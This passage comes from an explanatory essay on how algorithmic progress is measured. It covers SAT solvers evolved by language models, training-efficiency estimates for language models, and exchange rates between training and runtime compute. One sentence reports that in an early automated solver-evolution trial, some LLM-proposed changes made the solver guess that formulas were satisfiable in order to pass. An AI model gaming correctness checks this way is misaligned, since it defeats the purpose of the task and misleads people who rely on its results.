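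Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, applied this loop to entire solvers. Their system, SATLUTION, started with five solvers from the 2024 SAT competition and improved them over 70 cycles, using only that year's formulas for feedback. On the 2025 formulas, its three best solvers decided 347, 345 and 344, while the top two from the 2025 competition decided 334 and 331 on the same machines. The gain can't come from tuning to the 2025 formulas, since they weren't used in development.

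Each cycle took roughly an hour on 800 CPU nodes. Seventy full cycles would come to 56,000 node-hours, or more than six years on a single node, excluding the computing for the language models. The system also had to discard faulty solvers. In an early trial of 20 cycles without fixed rules about correctness, seven versions failed and eight were much slower. Some of the proposed changes made the solver guess that a formula was satisfiable.

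AE-Kissat-MAB, the 2025 winner and one of the opponents Yu and colleagues describe as human-designed, was partly the work of language models, according to Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*. Yu and colleagues' result therefore compares two ways of using language models more than it compares machines with people.

Green and colleagues had a coding agent write solvers from scratch for each of 189 families of formulas. The formulas in a family share an origin, such as puzzles about placing rooks on a chessboard. One solver recognizes these puzzles and proves them unsatisfiable by counting rooks and rows. The agent saw 80% of each family, and the researchers tested the solvers on the rest. An average run cost $37 and took an hour and a half.

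The researchers compared the best new solver for each family with whichever of four recent competition winners did best on that family's training formulas. The new solvers' scores were better by a geometric mean factor of 12, or 5 when the time needed to check the answers was included. On one family, including the checking time turned a 917-fold advantage into a 3.6-fold disadvantage, because the new solver quickly produced proofs that took a very long time to check. In that case, the work had moved to the proof checker, which runs after the solver, rather than to a program that runs before it.

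These factors are ratios of PAR2 scores, not runtime speedups, and each unsolved formula counted as 1,200 seconds, twice the limit. On one family the ratio was about 323,000, but much of that may reflect the penalty, since no solver could score worse than 1,200 seconds before checking. The new solvers can also do badly on formulas unlike those they were trained on. In one family, a single formula had renamed variables and reordered clauses, unlike any in the training set, and it made the new solver's score about 10,000 times worse than the older solver's. Without that formula, the new solver's score was 14 times better. Specialization does not rule out wider use, however. A general-purpose solver that the researchers built from over a hundred prototypes won the SAT track of the 2026 competition.

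### What a runtime comparison should disclose

To be comparable with a training estimate, a runtime series should include the amount of computing used for the finished program's training data, training, tuning and tables, and the hardware used. It should list development tests separately, along with any data or code taken from earlier systems if the computing used to produce it isn't counted. It should also include which instances the developers used for tuning, how much memory the tables need, and whether the running time includes checking. A test with the learned or tuned part switched off, like the one Stockfish's developers ran in 2020, is the most useful addition because it shows how much of the gain depends on offline work.

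There is a good case for ignoring the offline computing anyway. Anyone can download Stockfish with its network included, and a few GPU-hours and core-months spread over all of its users' games come to almost nothing per move. A user deciding whether to upgrade needs to consider only runtime. Green and colleagues likewise treat construction time as fully amortized for a solver with unlimited future use, although they still count the money spent on building it.

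The argument depends on the program getting that much use. In their simulations, writing a new solver saved time on most families only for workloads above about 2,000 formulas, and the families in their benchmark collection contain 168 formulas on average. The argument also doesn't answer Christiano's objection to counting learned evaluation that earlier programmers lacked the compute to produce. If heavy use makes offline compute negligible for a chess engine, it does the same for a language model that answers billions of queries, and the training savings that Ho and colleagues measure would then hardly matter.

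## Language-model training, 2012 to 2023

Estimates of progress in language models count only the compute used in training. Researchers took this measure from image recognition, where the baseline was AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test images in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Hernandez and Brown trained later designs from scratch until the designs matched that accuracy. By 2019 the most efficient design needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months.

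Each gain is the product of two factors, fewer passes through the training images and fewer operations per pass:

| Design | Reduction in passes | Reduction in operations per pass | Training gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet needs 2.6 times as many operations per pass as AlexNet, but it learns in so few passes that its total is still lower.

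The factor of 44 depends on details of the training runs. AlexNet came within half a percentage point of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping it there would reduce the factor to 30. For the newer designs, Hernandez and Brown lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) smoothly instead of in sudden steps. This often raised the measured gain by a factor of 2 to 4.

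The choice of target matters far more. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach several levels of accuracy halved. For networks whose first guess is right 60% of the time, it halved every 7.7 months, or about a threefold gain per year. At 88% it halved every 0.67 months, which would be about a 250,000-fold gain per year. Only the newest networks came near 88%, so that trend must rest on a short period.

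### One trend through hundreds of models

Ho and colleagues did not retrain old language models to a common target. They collected published results for 231 models, with each model's size, amount of training data, date and loss on one of three standard text collections. Then they fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from size and data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model can avoid. The second term shrinks as the number of parameters N grows, and the third shrinks as the number of training tokens D grows. Ho and colleagues represented better methods by replacing N and D with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially with the publication date. If a 2020 model has a lower loss than a 2016 model of the same size trained on the same amount of data, only this growth can account for the difference in the formula.

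Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so savings in parameters and data multiply. If better methods halve the parameters needed every 12 months and the tokens needed every 24 months, the compute needed halves every 8 months, because 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8. Ho and colleagues' preferred version of the formula estimates that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They tried about 90 versions, and the ten that best predicted held-out models gave a median halving time of 7.8 months.

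The factor of 22,000 comes from extending this trend from 2014, the date of the earliest model with known training compute, to 2023. It equals 14.4 halvings of 7.8 months each, or a little over nine years. A halving time of 8.4 months would give a factor of about 11,000 over the same period, and the ends of the confidence interval would give about 230 and 34 million. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive and note that their data do not directly show a gain of even 10,000. They would not expect to see one, since early researchers hardly ever trained models with very large amounts of compute.

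Developers also adopted better methods and used more compute at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate, as in Thompson and colleagues' regression on chess ratings. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the formula assigns the same quality of methods to every model from the same date, although some laboratories are ahead of others. If the better laboratories also use more compute, the fit overestimates the contribution of compute and underestimates that of methods. If they use less because their methods require less, the errors are reversed.

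Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, discusses the objection in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He accepts that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower and calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

### What the individual improvements add up to

If methods improved 22,000-fold, it should be possible to list the improvements and multiply their gains. Gundlach and colleagues tried this by replacing components of a small modern Transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, with older ones, one at a time. They measured how much more compute each variant needed to get down to a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant could reach.

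Most of the gains were small. A newer activation function, which transforms the signals inside each layer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. A newer way to encode word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44. Rescaling the signals before each block of the network instead of after it reduced it by a factor of 1.87, while a simpler rescaling method reduced it by a factor of only 1.09. Different learning-rate schedules changed the compute needed by less than 5%.

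If the separate gains multiplied, a Transformer with all four older components would need 3.55 times as much compute as the modern one. When Gundlach and colleagues built it, it needed only 1.33 times as much. They compare putting one old component in a modern Transformer to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where the engine might perform worse than it did in the Model T. Old components work better with each other than with new ones, so testing them one at a time exaggerates what each replacement contributed.

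The same pattern appeared with the LSTM (long short-term memory), the leading design before the Transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, whereas a Transformer can draw directly on every earlier token. At a loss of 5.3, the modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, while the product of the separate gains was 21.7. These figures come from curves fitted to many runs. Individual runs gave 5.9 instead of 7.9 for the LSTM and 2.7 instead of 1.33 for the older Transformer, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

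Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for improvements they had not tested:

- about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token
- about 3 for better training data
- about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens

With the measured 7.9, the total is about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 between the list and Ho and colleagues' 22,000.

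### From small models to 2023 budgets

Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the missing factor with a gain f(C) that grows with the compute budget. They trained Transformers of 12 sizes and LSTMs of 16 sizes on the same web text and fitted a curve to each design:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here 1.9 is the estimated unavoidable loss. The exponent α is 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so halving the avoidable part of the loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute with the Transformer and about 31,000 times as much with the LSTM. Each halving therefore widens the compute gap between them by a factor of about 18. The gain was a factor of 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a stricter threshold.

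The factor of 29 already seems to involve some extrapolation. On the fitted curves, a gain of that size occurs where the Transformer uses about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations and the LSTM would need nearly 10¹⁸. The largest LSTM, with 20.5 million parameters and 40 training tokens per parameter, used about 10¹⁷ operations.

To estimate the gain for a leading model of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations:

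| Change | Gain at the 2023 budget |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 |
| Improvements with the same gain at any budget | 2.6 |
| Total | About 3,360 |

The second change was in how developers divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training data. Under the Kaplan scaling rule, which OpenAI researchers published in 2020, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much data. Under the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule, as Gundlach and colleagues apply it, the model would be 2.8 times as large and use 3.5 times as much data. The older rule wastes more compute as budgets grow, which may be why nobody corrected it sooner.

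A total gain of 3,360-fold over eleven years averages 2.1-fold a year. The two estimates still differ by a factor of 6.5, and better data and tokenization, which the 3,360 figure excludes, could explain much of the difference. For small models trained with 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain could be as low as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues give for ten years of hardware progress.

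The estimate's weakest point is that it extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM run. With the curves held in place at 10¹⁶ operations, the total would be 485 if the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller and 35,860 if it were 25% larger. If the curves could also shift at that point, the range would be 17 to 2.16 million. The first version of the paper, from 2025, gave a total of 6,930, and the revision halved that figure.

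The baseline is also a single kind of LSTM, with one layer. A two-layer version did worse at every size tested, but a different LSTM might work best with a budget 100,000 times larger. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that similar effort might have improved the LSTM's curve. The short training texts of 128 tokens create a bias in the other direction, since Transformers may have a larger advantage on long texts, as Ho and colleagues mention.

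The experiments therefore give good evidence that the gain grows with scale among small models, and much weaker evidence for its size in 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) goes further and treats the paper as conclusive proof that the usual model, in which capability equals algorithmic quality A times training compute T, is wrong. As an extreme alternative it offers

capability = min(A, T) × T

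With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further has no effect unless T also increases.

### One switch or continuous progress

When an algorithm's advantage grows with scale, a yearly rate of algorithmic progress can partly reflect rising budgets. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines that developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then change only the budget until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold as budgets rise, a study like Ho and colleagues' might report a tenfold improvement in algorithms after 2018, even though the algorithms stayed the same after the switch. Byrnes concludes that the halving time of about eight months is mostly an artifact of the method.

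A commenter replied that because the data include many models from after 2018 with different dates and budgets, the fit should show if later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute. That is right in principle, but dates and budgets rise together so closely that their effects are very hard to separate with these data. Ho and colleagues tested versions of their formula in which the exponents change over time, and these predicted held-out models almost as well as the version they chose.

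Ho and colleagues' separate estimate for the Transformer shows how much the assumption matters. They modeled the Transformer as reducing loss by a fixed percentage and found a 7.2-fold gain at a budget of 10²⁵ operations and a 6.6-fold gain at 10²². Gundlach and colleagues found a 352-fold gain at a budget close to 10²². The two estimates use different baselines, since Ho and colleagues compared Transformers with a mixture of older designs after allowing for the yearly trend. If the Transformer's advantage grew with budget, the yearly trend would already have included much of it.

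Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which the growth rate of the efficiency gain depends entirely on the reference algorithm. They consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that are identical in design but trained with increasing amounts of compute. The gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while the gain over an ordinary "dense" Transformer, which uses the whole network for every token, stays at a factor of 2.

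For example, if the first model's gain over the LSTM is 1,000, the next two have gains of 1,630 and about 2,660. These numbers correctly describe how much compute an LSTM would need to match each model, but they aren't evidence that anyone found a better algorithm in those two years, or that a new model will beat last year's design at the same budget. Similarly, Rebel needed a larger multiple of Stockfish's computing at higher levels of play, although neither program had changed.

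Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 total less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. He says he is no expert on the topic, and the figure is partly a guess. A commenter listed many newer techniques that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. One of the paper's authors replied that they wanted to explain Ho and colleagues' result, which only covers up to the first half of 2023.

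As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small open-source model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 and training nanochat costs $73, a factor of about 600 in seven years. Byrnes suggests that this is the product of factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for more efficient use of the chips and 8 for better data, but many other combinations would fit equally well. The drop in cost confirms that training as a whole improved rapidly, but it is weak evidence of how much algorithms contributed.

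### Higher estimates for 2023 to 2025

Several newer studies compare models at equal benchmark scores instead of equal loss, and they mostly find faster progress. The highest estimate is from Scher (2025), *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the governance team of MIRI, an AI safety organization. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher fitted a trend line to the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. The median trend was a 16-fold reduction in training compute per year. A weighted average of the trends, with weights Scher chose by judgment, was a 57-fold reduction per year, rounded to 60 in the title.

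The trends for single scores vary widely. At a score of 45, Scher found a reduction of about 30,000-fold a year, based on six models released within seven months. At a score of 50, the reduction was 2.1-fold a year, based on two models released five weeks apart. Over such short periods, small differences between companies turn into very large yearly rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and reached a similar score with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, over a year.

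Commenters objected that the results depended heavily on two models that used unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16, so the median is more robust. Scher expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

Scher measures "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a result that a model has already achieved. A developer who is catching up can use distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of its training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on. The same omission occurred with Chessformer, which learned from games that an earlier network had generated.

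Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, excluded distilled models for this reason. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model and assumed that

score = k × ln(training compute) + b

The constant k describes how much extra compute helps, and b describes the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across families of Llama models, in which Meta used the same methods at different sizes. Among models that led in capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain is therefore a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

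This estimate is very sensitive to k. The first two Llama families give yearly gains of 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1 gives 20. Extra compute helped less in Llama 3.1, so better methods have to explain more of the improvement. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is 1 to 50. The formula also assumes the same gain at every compute budget, because there was too little data to test whether it varies with scale.

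An experiment with small models points to a much lower rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined seven published model designs with seven public collections of training text from 2019 to 2025 and trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ operations. Judged by scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, newer data gave a 12.0-fold gain and newer designs a 3.7-fold gain, which multiply to 44. But the newest design with the newest data improved on the oldest pair by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. As with Gundlach and colleagues' components, multiplying the separate gains overstates the total.

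Patel and Han expect their result to miss gains that appear only in larger models, and they left out synthetic data and text written by paid experts. They suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which can learn more from poorer text. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence about the leading models, but because they set the budgets themselves, it avoids the statistical problem of separating the effects of methods from those of budgets.

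| Estimate | Period | What it holds equal | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss on three text collections | 2.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss on web text, extended to the largest budgets | 2.1 |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Score on ten benchmarks, small models | 1.6 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Up to 2025 | Combined capability score | 6 |
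| Scher | 2023–2025 | Benchmark index score, catch-up only | 16 to 60 |

The higher estimates do not show that algorithms began to improve faster in 2023. Training after the initial phase and data aimed at particular tasks can raise benchmark scores, but may hardly affect loss on ordinary text. Developers can also tune models to the benchmarks, much as solver developers tune to public instances. Anson Ho's best guess for all training is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He finds even that rate puzzling, because it implies a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which have broadly similar designs and were released almost six years apart.

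### The cost of running the models

These numbers exclude the compute needed to run the finished model, which can fall, rise or stay the same when training compute falls. GoogLeNet cut training compute by a factor of 4.3 compared with AlexNet, but it needs about 2.6 times as many operations per image. EfficientNet-b0 cut training compute 44-fold but operations per image only about twofold.

The Chinchilla correction can reduce the compute needed to run a language model much more than the compute needed to train it. By the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use, a developer following the older rule with 1.3 × 10²² operations would train a model of about 50 billion parameters. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model of about 3.2 billion parameters reaches the same loss with 3.7 times less training compute. Because the operations needed to process a token are roughly proportional to the number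 of parameters, the smaller model also takes about one-sixteenth as much compute to run. The total of 3,360 includes only the 3.7-fold training saving.

Other runtime savings don't appear in the training estimates. Patel and Han mention grouped-query attention, which Llama 3 uses to reduce the memory needed to generate text, and which gives no gain by their measure. Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering, distort the comparison in the opposite direction. They reach higher scores partly by using more compute for every answer, and Scher agrees that this makes training compute a poorer measure of the total compute needed to reach a given score.

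Developers also sacrifice training efficiency to reduce running costs. According to Patel and Han, developers train leading models on up to 100 times more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends for models of that size, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Such a model uses more training compute than its performance requires, so the choice appears as a loss in estimates of training efficiency, even when heavy use makes it sensible.

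## Trading training compute for runtime compute in board games and reasoning models

Some systems can reach the same performance with more training compute and less runtime compute, or the reverse. Measuring this trade-off shows how much runtime compute replaces a given factor of training compute. If this exchange rate were stable, one could convert the training savings measured for language models into equivalent runtime speedups and compare them with those measured for solvers and chess engines.

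### Training against search in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the exchange rate between training and runtime compute in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a hexagonal grid, each trying to connect two opposite sides. Jones trained about 200 agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with training budgets between 10¹² and 10¹⁷ operations.

The agents follow the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and returns promising moves and an estimate of who is winning. During a game, Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible continuations, runs the network on each new position, and looks further into the moves that seem best so far. More training improves the network's output, and more runtime compute allows a larger tree. With a one-node tree, the agent chooses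 its move directly from the network's output for the current position.

Until an agent gets close to perfect play, ten times the training adds about 500 Elo. Each doubling adds about 150 Elo, enough to take 70% of the points against an agent with half the training. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes a similar pattern in Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and Checkers, where each doubling of training adds a constant number of Elo points over at least part of the range.

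Jones measured the trade itself only on the 9×9 board. To read the exchange rate, picture a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and runtime compute per move on the vertical axis, both logarithmic. A line through all agents of equal strength slopes downward, because better-trained agents need less search. The exchange rate r is the steepness of that line:

r = log(factor of runtime compute saved) / log(factor of training compute added)

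Jones found that increasing training compute tenfold cuts the runtime compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 15, so r = log 15 / log 10, or about 1.18. If the relationship stays linear on a log-log scale, increasing training compute 100-fold cuts runtime compute by a factor of about 15², or 225.

Training compute can replace runtime compute only until the agent searches a single node per move. An agent that searches 225 nodes could drop to one after 100 times as much training, if its network stayed the same size. Further training would make it stronger but could not reduce the compute it uses per move.

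Runtime compute can replace some training compute even though runtime budgets are tiny by comparison. According to Jones, this is because a search only has to find a good move in the current position, whereas training has to improve play across all positions.

### Five ways to make the trade

Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson surveyed such trades in Epoch AI's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023). They estimated how far each method can go before the exchange becomes very inefficient, which they set at a marginal rate of 6 to 1:

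| Method | Training compute | Runtime compute |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller language model, more training text | 16 times more | 5 times less |
| Pruning a trained network | About 10 times more | About 10 times less |
| Larger search tree in Hex | Up to 40 times less | Up to 40 times more |
| Many attempts, few submitted | 10 times less | 28 times more |
| Many attempts, all checked | 1,000 to 10,000 times less | 100,000 to 1 million times more |

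These ratios don't show how much training compute and runtime compute differ in absolute terms. Villalobos and Atkinson put GPT-3's training at 3 × 10²³ operations and a single run of the network at 3 × 10¹¹. Cutting its training compute tenfold would save 2.7 × 10²³ operations, and using ten times the compute at runtime would add 2.7 × 10¹² operations per token. Whether this trade reduces total compute depends on how many tokens people generate.

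The scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β implies a limit on the first method. Suppose the size term A/N^α and the data term B/D^β are equal, and α is 1/3. Unlimited data would remove only the data term, so the size term can at most double if the loss L is to stay the same. The number of parameters N, and with it the runtime compute per token, can therefore fall by a factor of at most 2³ = 8.

Pruning repeatedly removes the connections with the smallest weights and retrains the network. If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, the network shrinks to a tenth of its original size in about ten rounds. Each round uses less compute than the one before, and the total comes to about 4.5 times the original training compute. At the largest scale, this was the most favorable tradeoff in the survey, but Villalobos and Atkinson suspect that those networks were overfitting and that harder tasks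 would not allow such savings.

A replication and extension of Jones's Hex experiment found that the exchange rate between training and search changes with playing strength. Among weak agents, ten times the training replaces a little over 40 times the search, so r is about 1.6. Among strong agents, 40 times the training replaces only about 13 times the search, and r falls to about 0.7. Within 500 Elo of perfect play, a larger network is no longer enough without more search, and at perfect play training and search can no longer be traded for each other.

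Villalobos and Atkinson's rate for weak agents is well above Jones's 1.18 for the same game. To isolate the effect of search, they used only agents whose developers had balanced network size and training in one particular way. The exchange rate therefore depends on which other factors are allowed to vary, even within a single game.

Repeated attempts work best when a computer can check every answer, as with a program that has to pass automatic tests. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, called pass@k, is

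pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. If the system may submit only ten of its attempts, it has to guess which are right, and further attempts eventually stop helping. Villalobos and Atkinson have little confidence in the millionfold figure for checked attempts. The figure comes from extrapolating over twice the range of the data from AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming system, and success levelled off on an easier set of mathematics problems even when any correct attempt counted.

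### The ninefold gain from reasoning training

Reasoning models allow a similar trade in language tasks. OpenAI trained the first, o1 (2024), partly with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI (2025), in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, expressed the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. They fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts the scores of OpenAI's GPT models from their pretraining compute, meaning the compute used in the initial phase of learning to predict text. From the curve, they read off the compute at which a GPT model would match o1-high, which is o1 at its highest reasoning effort. They then divided by the training compute of GPT-4o,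 the model that OpenAI probably started from:

gain = C(GPT model that matches o1-high) / C(GPT-4o) ≈ 9

The curve is based on few models, and newer GPT models also had better training methods. Some of the improvement attributed to compute therefore came from better methods, so the curve overstates the effect of extra compute and makes the gain from reasoning look too small. For a similar pair of Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Ho and Berg found gains between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. About a tenth of the benchmarks they examined showed essentially no benefit from reasoning.

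The factor of 9 counts only training compute. Ho and Berg think reasoning training added less than 20% to that compute, but the model generates far more tokens per answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and extended thinking multiplied its output by a further 10 to 20, for a total of roughly 20 to 60 times as many.

Under the Chinchilla rule, a GPT-4o with nine times the training compute would have about three times as many parameters and so need about three times as much compute per token. If o1 resembles Claude, a developer could therefore reach the same score with either 9 times GPT-4o's training compute and 3 times its runtime compute per answer, or at most 1.2 times its training compute and roughly 20 to 60 times its runtime compute per answer.

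Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, separated the two effects for the Claude models in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). He drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths and estimated what it would score with answers as short as the older model's:

| Benchmark | Points gained at equal length | Points gained from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
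|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ho and Berg had estimated a roughly even split. They compared the models with extended thinking switched off, but the newer model still wrote longer answers, and Ord counts the extra length as runtime compute. Both analyses assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

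However, more runtime compute could not have replaced the reasoning training, which made long answers useful. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o1 probably does more than just elaborate step-by-step prompting* describes a test in which Epoch AI gave GPT-4o many more tokens, either to revise its answers or to take a majority vote among them. On GPQA, GPT-4o never came close to o1-preview, an early version of o1. Epoch AI extrapolated that $1,000 of output would still leave it more than 10 percentage points behind. At least with these two methods, GPT-4o can't reach o1-preview's level with any number of tokens, so there is no exchange rate between training and runtime compute at that level.

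### Reinforcement learning against longer answers

Once a model can reason, its developer can choose between more reinforcement learning and longer answers. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord estimated the rate of exchange between the two from charts that OpenAI published for o1. On AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, 100 times the runtime compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times the reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that pace, matching the gain from 100 times the runtime compute would take 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute, so r is 0.5.

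Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this estimate relies on a few data points and that the slope depends on the algorithm. In one study at much smaller scales, a newer reinforcement learning method improved scores more than twice as steeply as an older one. Doubling the slope would raise r to 1.

The rate also depends on which training compute one counts. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and o3 needs about a third as many tokens for the same score. In Ord's illustration, this raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute, an increase of 9%. The upgrade looks like a poor trade if r is measured against reinforcement learning compute alone (about 0.5), but an excellent one if r is measured against total training compute (about 13). The higher rate can't last, because further tenfold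 increases in reinforcement learning would soon dominate the total.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared many released models by total training compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. The paper gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 25, but these token counts differ by a factor of only 14.

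The difference in compute is probably even less than a factor of 14, since smaller models use fewer operations per token. If the models followed the Chinchilla rule, the smaller ones would have about a third as many parameters, and the difference would shrink to a factor of 4 or 5. The two groups may also differ in release date and training methods, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than Jones's experiment.

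### One law for training and repeated sampling

Most of these estimates take trained models as given and then vary the runtime compute. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, instead asked how to train a model that will make many attempts at each question. They added a fourth term to the scaling law, for the number of attempts k:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

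Here L is the average of −log(pass@k) over the questions, so it is higher when all k attempts fail more often. Training takes 6ND operations, and k attempts take 2Nk operations per token. With a fixed runtime budget, a model half the size can therefore make twice as many attempts. This favors smaller models trained on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, a practice known as overtraining.

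Roberts and colleagues fitted the law to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, then compared real models at equal budgets. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, an overtrained model with 37 million parameters scored 49.9%. The best model that followed the Chinchilla rule had 455 million parameters and scored 27.3%. The compute formulas give about 115 billion training tokens and 27 attempts per question for the small model, and 9 billion tokens and 2 attempts for the larger one.

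Overtrained models did best on all eight tasks, although on three of them even the best model solved fewer than 2% of the questions. The advantage remained after further training on three of the tasks. Roberts and colleagues also extrapolate the law to 10²⁵ operations, but no experiment has tested it near that scale.

The law also shows how an exchange rate changes along the way. With model size fixed, training compute is proportional to D and runtime compute to k. For small changes, the rate is then

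r = (β × data term) / (γ × sampling term)

Suppose both exponents are 0.3 and both terms are 0.2, so r starts at 1. Making about 100 times as many attempts cuts the sampling term to 0.05. The data term can then rise to 0.35 at the same L, which reduces the training data needed by a factor of about 6.5. Now r is 7, so saving another 1% of training takes 7% more attempts. Even infinitely many attempts would allow only a tenfold saving, because the data term can't exceed 0.4.

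This ceiling comes from the form of the equation. Roberts and colleagues also fitted a second formula, which models how the chance of success varies between questions. It leads to similar recommendations about training, but it predicts that pass@k approaches 100% as k grows.

In *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), Levi analyzes a simpler mathematical model in which training makes each extra attempt more valuable. The failure rate after k attempts falls as 1/k^b, and b grows with the amount of training data until it reaches a limit set by the hardest questions. Halving the failure rate takes four times as many attempts when b is 0.5 and twice as many when b is 1. Levi advises putting compute into training until b stops growing, and into more attempts after that.

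Both analyses assume that something reliably recognizes a correct answer. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) shows that if the judge is poor enough, error can rise once the number of attempts passes an optimum, because the judge has more chances to pick a bad answer. Halder and Pehlevan observed such an optimum when one language model judged another's answers to mathematics problems.

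### Converting a training gain into a runtime gain

Within a narrow range, an exchange rate makes training and runtime gains comparable. Suppose a new training method gives a Hex agent a compute-equivalent gain of 10. The developer can then cut search per move by a factor of about 15 while keeping the same training budget and playing strength. A training gain of 10 is therefore equivalent to a runtime gain of about 15. This holds for 9×9 Hex, at strengths where Jones's line is straight, and only if the agent searches enough to allow such a cut.

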